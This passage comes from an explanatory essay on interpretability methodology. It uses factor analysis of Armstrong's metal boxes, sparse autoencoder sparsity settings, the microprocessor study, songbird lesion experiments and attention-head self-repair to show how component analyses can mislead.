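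Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. A feature can go unselected because another one carries the same information, or because 4,096 sentences are too few to detect a weak effect. With valid knockoffs, the method limits how many features are selected by chance or only because they correlate with other features. A selected feature helps predict a review's sentiment, but the language model may not use it.

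## Tests on systems already understood

Researchers can use random networks and knockoffs to show that chance is enough to produce a component, but not to confirm that a component is correct, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare it with. Some have therefore applied the usual methods to systems whose parts they already knew.

### Sixty-three metal boxes

In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) invented an analyst, Tom Swift, who knows factor analysis but no geometry and has to classify 63 solid metal boxes. Armstrong chose each box's thickness and width at random from the whole numbers 1 to 4, and its length from 1 to 6, but no box could be thicker than it was wide or wider than it was long. There were seven boxes of each of nine metals.

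Swift's staff took 11 measurements of every box. Thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound determine the other six, which are volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and internal diagonal length. Weight, for example, is thickness × width × length × density.

Swift ran PCA, kept the components with eigenvalues above 1, rotated them while keeping them perpendicular, and interpreted only loadings of about 0.7 or more. The three remaining factors accounted for 90.7% of the variance. The table leaves out the signs of the loadings.

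| Swift's name for the factor | Measurements with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness 0.94, volume 0.93, surface area 0.86, width 0.74, weight 0.72, edge length 0.70 |
| Intensity | Density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 |
| Shortness | Length 0.95, diagonal 0.88, cross-sectional area 0.74 |

Swift's three dimensions explained 90.7% of the variance, but the boxes had five dimensions, which together would have explained all of it. One of his three also mixes thickness with width.

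Swift could also have wrongly concluded from a single correlation, 0.969, that surface area and volume are interchangeable. A 4 × 4 × 4 cube and a 6 × 6 × 1 slab both have a surface area of 96, but their volumes are 64 and 36. His sample contained no such slab because none of its boxes was wider than 4.

The fourth component had an eigenvalue of 0.55, so Swift's rule excluded it. When Armstrong kept it, the rotated factors corresponded to thickness, width, length and intensity, which still combined density and cost. This was much closer to the truth, but Armstrong doubted that Swift would have preferred it, since Swift had no theory to judge it by. Adding nine more properties, such as hardness and melting point, did not help. Swift got five factors, which he called impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

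### How many factors to keep

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Armstrong had shown the effects of poor choices, not a failure of factor analysis. The original data were unavailable, so they used a table of correlations that Ledyard Tucker had produced in 1970 using similar rules. Swift's procedure gave nearly the same three factors on this table. They then changed the procedure, starting with the rule for choosing the number of factors.

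Swift's rule drops components with eigenvalues below 1. After rescaling, every measurement has variance 1, so these components account for less variance than a single measurement. The rule comes from Guttman's 1954 theorem, which gives a lower limit on the number of factors when the model is exactly true and the correlations come from the whole population. Analysts apply the rule to samples and treat the lower limit as the actual number of factors. In samples of pure noise, the eigenvalues scatter around 1, and many exceed it. For the table of random numbers in the first section, the rule would keep more than 40 components.

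Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison against chance, much like the surrogate data in the previous section:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation table and put them in order.
2. Do the same for random data with the same number of rows and columns.
3. Keep factors for as long as each real eigenvalue is larger than the random one of the same rank.

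Preacher and MacCallum put estimated communalities on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, as Thurstone did. The first five eigenvalues were 6.85, 1.65, 1.08, 0.52 and 0.09. The fourth is well below 1 but larger than the fourth eigenvalue from random data, so parallel analysis keeps four factors. The scree test, in which the analyst plots the eigenvalues in order and keeps those before the last large drop, also gives four.

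### The boxes analysed again

They also used factor analysis instead of PCA and let the factors correlate. The dimensions of Armstrong's boxes are correlated because he required that no box be thicker than it is wide, or wider than it is long. In 10,000 simulated boxes, thickness and width correlated at 0.60, width and length at 0.37, and thickness and length at 0.22. Swift's perpendicular axes could not represent these correlations. Thurstone had analysed boxes with oblique axes decades earlier, pointing out that a tall box is also likely to be thick and wide.

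These are the new loadings. On oblique factors, a loading can exceed 1.

| | Density and cost | Thickness | Width | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.00 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Cost per pound | 0.75 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Thickness | −0.04 | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Width | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 |
| Length | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 |
| Weight | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
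| Volume | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Surface area | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Cross-sectional area | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Edge length | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Diagonal | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

This is a great improvement, and it supports the claim that Swift's defaults caused much of the failure. Cross-sectional area, which is width times length, now loads on width and length but not on thickness. Density and cost per pound still share a factor, but no method of this kind could have separated them, because a common factor has to affect at least two measurements and cost per pound affects only its own.

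Volume remains a problem because it is a product. In a linear model, one more unit of thickness always adds the same amount of volume, but it actually adds 6 to a box with a base of 2 by 3 and 24 to a box with a base of 4 by 6. Taking logarithms would help by turning the product into a sum, but total edge length, which is already a sum, would no longer be one. The true formula also treats all three dimensions alike, whereas the loadings of 0.81, 0.17 and 0.13 suggest that volume depends mostly on thickness. This is probably because thickness is the smallest dimension, so an extra unit of it has the largest effect on volume in this sample.

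This error barely shows in the explained variance. When Preacher and MacCallum repeated Swift's analysis with four perpendicular components, volume had loadings of 0.84, 0.35 and 0.38 on three of them and almost none on the fourth. The squares of these loadings add up to 0.97, so a linear model can explain 97% of the variance in volume over this range of boxes and still get the formula wrong.

The new factors were also easy to name because thickness, width and length were among the 11 measurements. They would have been harder to recognise from volumes, areas and diagonals alone. Armstrong's advice to write down a theory first, including the expected number of factors and any transformations, still makes sense. But even without a theory, parallel analysis would have given Swift a reason to prefer four factors.

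### The wrong number of active features

People who train sparse autoencoders face a similar choice. Besides the size of the dictionary, they must choose L0, the average number of features active per input. Researchers usually treat this choice as a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, with no correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial data made from known features.

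The main data set had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features occurred at different rates and were correlated, and on average 11 were active at once. An autoencoder set to use 11 features at once recovered all 50. One set to 18 got many right and blended others. One set to 5 learned only mixtures of correlated features.

With only five features active, the wrong dictionary that the autoencoder had learned had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. The mixtures therefore did not come from a failure of training, and choosing between the two dictionaries by reconstruction error at the same sparsity would have selected the wrong one.

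An example with two features shows how this happens. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each feature has a strength of 1 when it occurs, so the inputs are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time.

| Direction used | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
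| The first feature, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A mixture along (0.6, 0.4) | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The true direction gives no error when the first feature occurs alone, but misses the second feature when the two occur together. The mixture is slightly wrong in both cases but has less error overall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed only one direction in this example. If the dictionary instead has one direction for the first feature and another for the two combined, the error falls to zero. This is the "blue square" problem from the section on sparse coding, caused here by an overly strict limit on active features.

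They also prove that if some inputs have more active features than the setting allows, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. The proof assumes perpendicular features and an autoencoder without biases. Under these assumptions, features should mix whenever they occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. In their experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, perhaps because the trained autoencoders had biases that could supply the average of whatever was missing. The proof therefore helps explain why mixing can lower the error, but is less useful for predicting when mixing will happen.

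The order of settings also matters. Autoencoders that started at 20 active features and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered.

For a real language model, nobody knows how many of the dictionary's features should be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since directions that share a component become more alike. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true number. They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply once the number of active features fell below about 200, and the features were best at recognising properties of text at about the same point. Most public autoencoders that list this number use fewer than 100.

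The figure of 200 is a rough guide. In one Gemma layer the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range, so it could be used to rule out very low settings but not to find the best one. At 750, some features in another layer seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, which suggests there may be no single right value. The result fits the finding of Peng and colleagues that a lost general feature returned when they allowed more features to be active, but having more active features made Gerasimov's TopK autoencoders slightly less stable.

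### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Both of these tests used data generated from a short list of causes. A computer chip is a harder case because it has thousands of parts that work together, but engineers still understand all of them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of several early home computers, as if it were a brain. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

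An engineer would describe the chip as a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts the instruction needs. These may include the registers, which each store one byte, and the arithmetic unit, which can add two bytes. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this description standard neuroscience methods would recover.

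They first damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. In 1,565 cases the damage made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and are not specialized for that game. If only one game happens to need a certain instruction before its first picture, the transistors that instruction depends on will look specific to that game.

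The researchers then treated a transistor switching from off to on as a spike and measured tuning curves. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. None of the five they illustrate is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arises because both the brightness and the transistors' activity change between stages of a game.

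Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors were weakly correlated, yet the group switched together far more often than independent transistors would. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in recordings of neurons. On the chip, this pattern is weak evidence of which parts exchange information. Average activity within regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain areas, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring influence from these averages identified some connections correctly and missed others, such as the effect of the accumulator, a register that holds results, on the other registers while the chip ran the game Pitfall.

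Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders to six components, using non-negative matrix factorisation, a linear component model in which scores and loadings can't be negative. They compared the components with 25 signals of known purpose. Two components followed the two phases of the clock that keeps the chip in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but they chose six components because six was easiest to interpret, and they present the clearest of 150 possible pairings.

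The clock and the read-write signal affect much of the chip at once, so a method for finding a few widely shared patterns is likely to detect them. The architecture, by contrast, concerns which part passes a number to which other part, and under what instruction. A register puts its contents on the shared wires only when a control signal is on, so what appears there is roughly the product of the control signal and the contents. A sum of six components can't represent that product.

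### How far the objections hold

A method could fail on a chip and still succeed on a brain, because the two differ in important ways. Neurons are noisy, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being designed by engineers. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules at all. Jonas and Kording accept most of these points.

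However, the chip is still a counterexample to the inference, like Thomson's dice. It contains sharply tuned units, parts needed for only one behaviour, and components that follow meaningful signals, and in each case the natural interpretation is wrong or tells us little. Someone who finds the same things in a brain or a language model needs further evidence for that interpretation. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the study to argue that examining a processor alone, even with interventions, may not explain the behaviour it produces.

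A stronger objection is that three games are very few behaviours. The chip was only starting them up, with nobody playing, so the data missed much of what it can do. The choice of experiments was also crude. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated the same arithmetic at every step. If a program only added, the transistors it needed would include the adder and exclude many parts used only by other instructions. Comparing these transistors with those needed by a program that only moved data would narrow the set further.

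This objection limits the conclusion considerably. The study tested the "naive" use of several methods, and Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes its aim as highlighting deficiencies in the understanding those methods give. The study does not show that no neuroscientist could work out the chip. Researchers cannot easily make an animal use a single computation in isolation, but they can choose every word that a language model receives, so they can often run the better experiments on language models.

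### Songbirds that recover

Lesioning part of the chip left the rest unchanged, which was an advantage over lesioning a brain, where the other parts react. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this reaction in zebra finches, whose learned song hardly varies from one performance to the next. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which most researchers believe generates the timing of the song.

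When the researchers silenced Nif in five birds with a drug, the songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. The same dose just above Nif had no effect. But when they destroyed Nif permanently in five birds, the songs were almost normal by the time the birds sang again two days later. The drug results alone would look like good evidence that Nif helps to produce the song.

To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds with successful lesions, HVC activity changed at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, song and average activity were largely back to normal. A computer model suggests that they recover because HVC neurons lower their firing thresholds. For example, a neuron that fires when its input reaches 10 might normally get 8 from its neighbours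 and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8 and falls silent, even though the connections that store the song are intact. If its threshold then drops to 7, it fires again.

So the song depended on Nif's input at that moment, but Nif did not store the song's pattern. The same discrepancy appeared in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the discovery was accidental. Bence Ölveczky, the senior researcher, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to make the lesion permanent. Ten days later, with no practice, the rat could still do the task.

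Some brief disturbances do not have this effect. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* used 200-millisecond flashes of light to disturb the fibres from Nif to HVC in four singing birds and found no measurable change in the song. The effect of a disturbance therefore depends on its size and duration as well as its location.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter* describes two structures in the primate brain that can each trigger eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who destroyed one and tested the animal only after it recovered might wrongly conclude that the structure played no part. Behavior can also recover without neural activity fully returning to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*,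 songbirds regained their song after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in the brain area HVC, but some activity there remained abnormal.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models also react to damage, and much faster. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and part of that vector directly raises or lowers the score of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda call this change in score the head's direct effect. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text.

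Suppose a head's direct effect on the score is 0.5. If nothing else changed, ablating it would lower the score by about 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating many of the later heads in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

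Part of the cause is surprisingly simple. Before the model calculates its scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so everything left in it counts for slightly more. If the correct token's score was 15 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the change in the score is

(0.02 × 15) − (1.02 × 0.5) = −0.21

which is close to the drop of 0.2 in the example, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of this rescaling at roughly 30%, but they treat the figure as an indication only.

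Removing a head also changes what other components do. If a later neuron normally cancels 70% of what a head adds, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the score falls by only 30% of the head's direct effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model has to supply a person's name. After the researchers ablated the three heads that copy the name, two heads that normally suppress copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair, the compensation by later components.

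Silencing Nif made it look more important to the song than it was, whereas self-repair can make an attention head look less important than it is. Both kinds of experiment are still useful. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so imperfect repair will rarely hide them. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline components, or when measuring exactly how much a component contributes.

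### Present, used and understood

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the songbirds and self-repair to distinguish three claims that researchers often confuse. The first is that information is present in a system, meaning an observer can read it from the activity. The second is that the information is used, meaning later stages depend on it. The third is that the component carrying the information performs a particular operation. Decoding can establish the first claim and a careful intervention can establish the second, but neither is enough to establish the third.

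An adder on the chip illustrates the difference. In its simplest form, it takes two binary digits and produces a sum digit, which is the exclusive-or of the inputs, and a carry digit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An observer might find that the carry digit correlates with the brightness of the screen, even if the chip doesn't use it to set the brightness. Lesioning the adder might stop Donkey Kong, which would show that the game needs the adder. To learn that the circuit adds, the experimenter has to set the inputs to all four combinations and check that the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2 in binary. A circuit that did something else, such as comparing the two digits, would produce different outputs.

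Hu and colleagues recommend such tests for neural networks. Researchers should state the operation they think a component performs, then predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it won't. Hu and colleagues also say that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and that the choice to study neurons, features or whole populations is itself a hypothesis. Once researchers know the roles of several components, the next task is to find out how those roles depend on one another and which parts of the explanation stay the same in other networks or conditions.

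Their example of dependence comes from mice preparing to move. Activity in both halves of the brain predicts the coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. This suggests that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown.

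These principles are sensible, but they are advice drawn from past cases, and following them takes much more work than labelling a feature. It also requires a good guess about what operation a component performs, which is easy for an adder but may be very hard for a component of a language model. Jonas and Kording proposed the chip as a testing ground for new methods, and it would be a good test of this one. An analyst who followed the principles without knowing any computer engineering should be able to identify the chip's registers, adders and instruction decoder.
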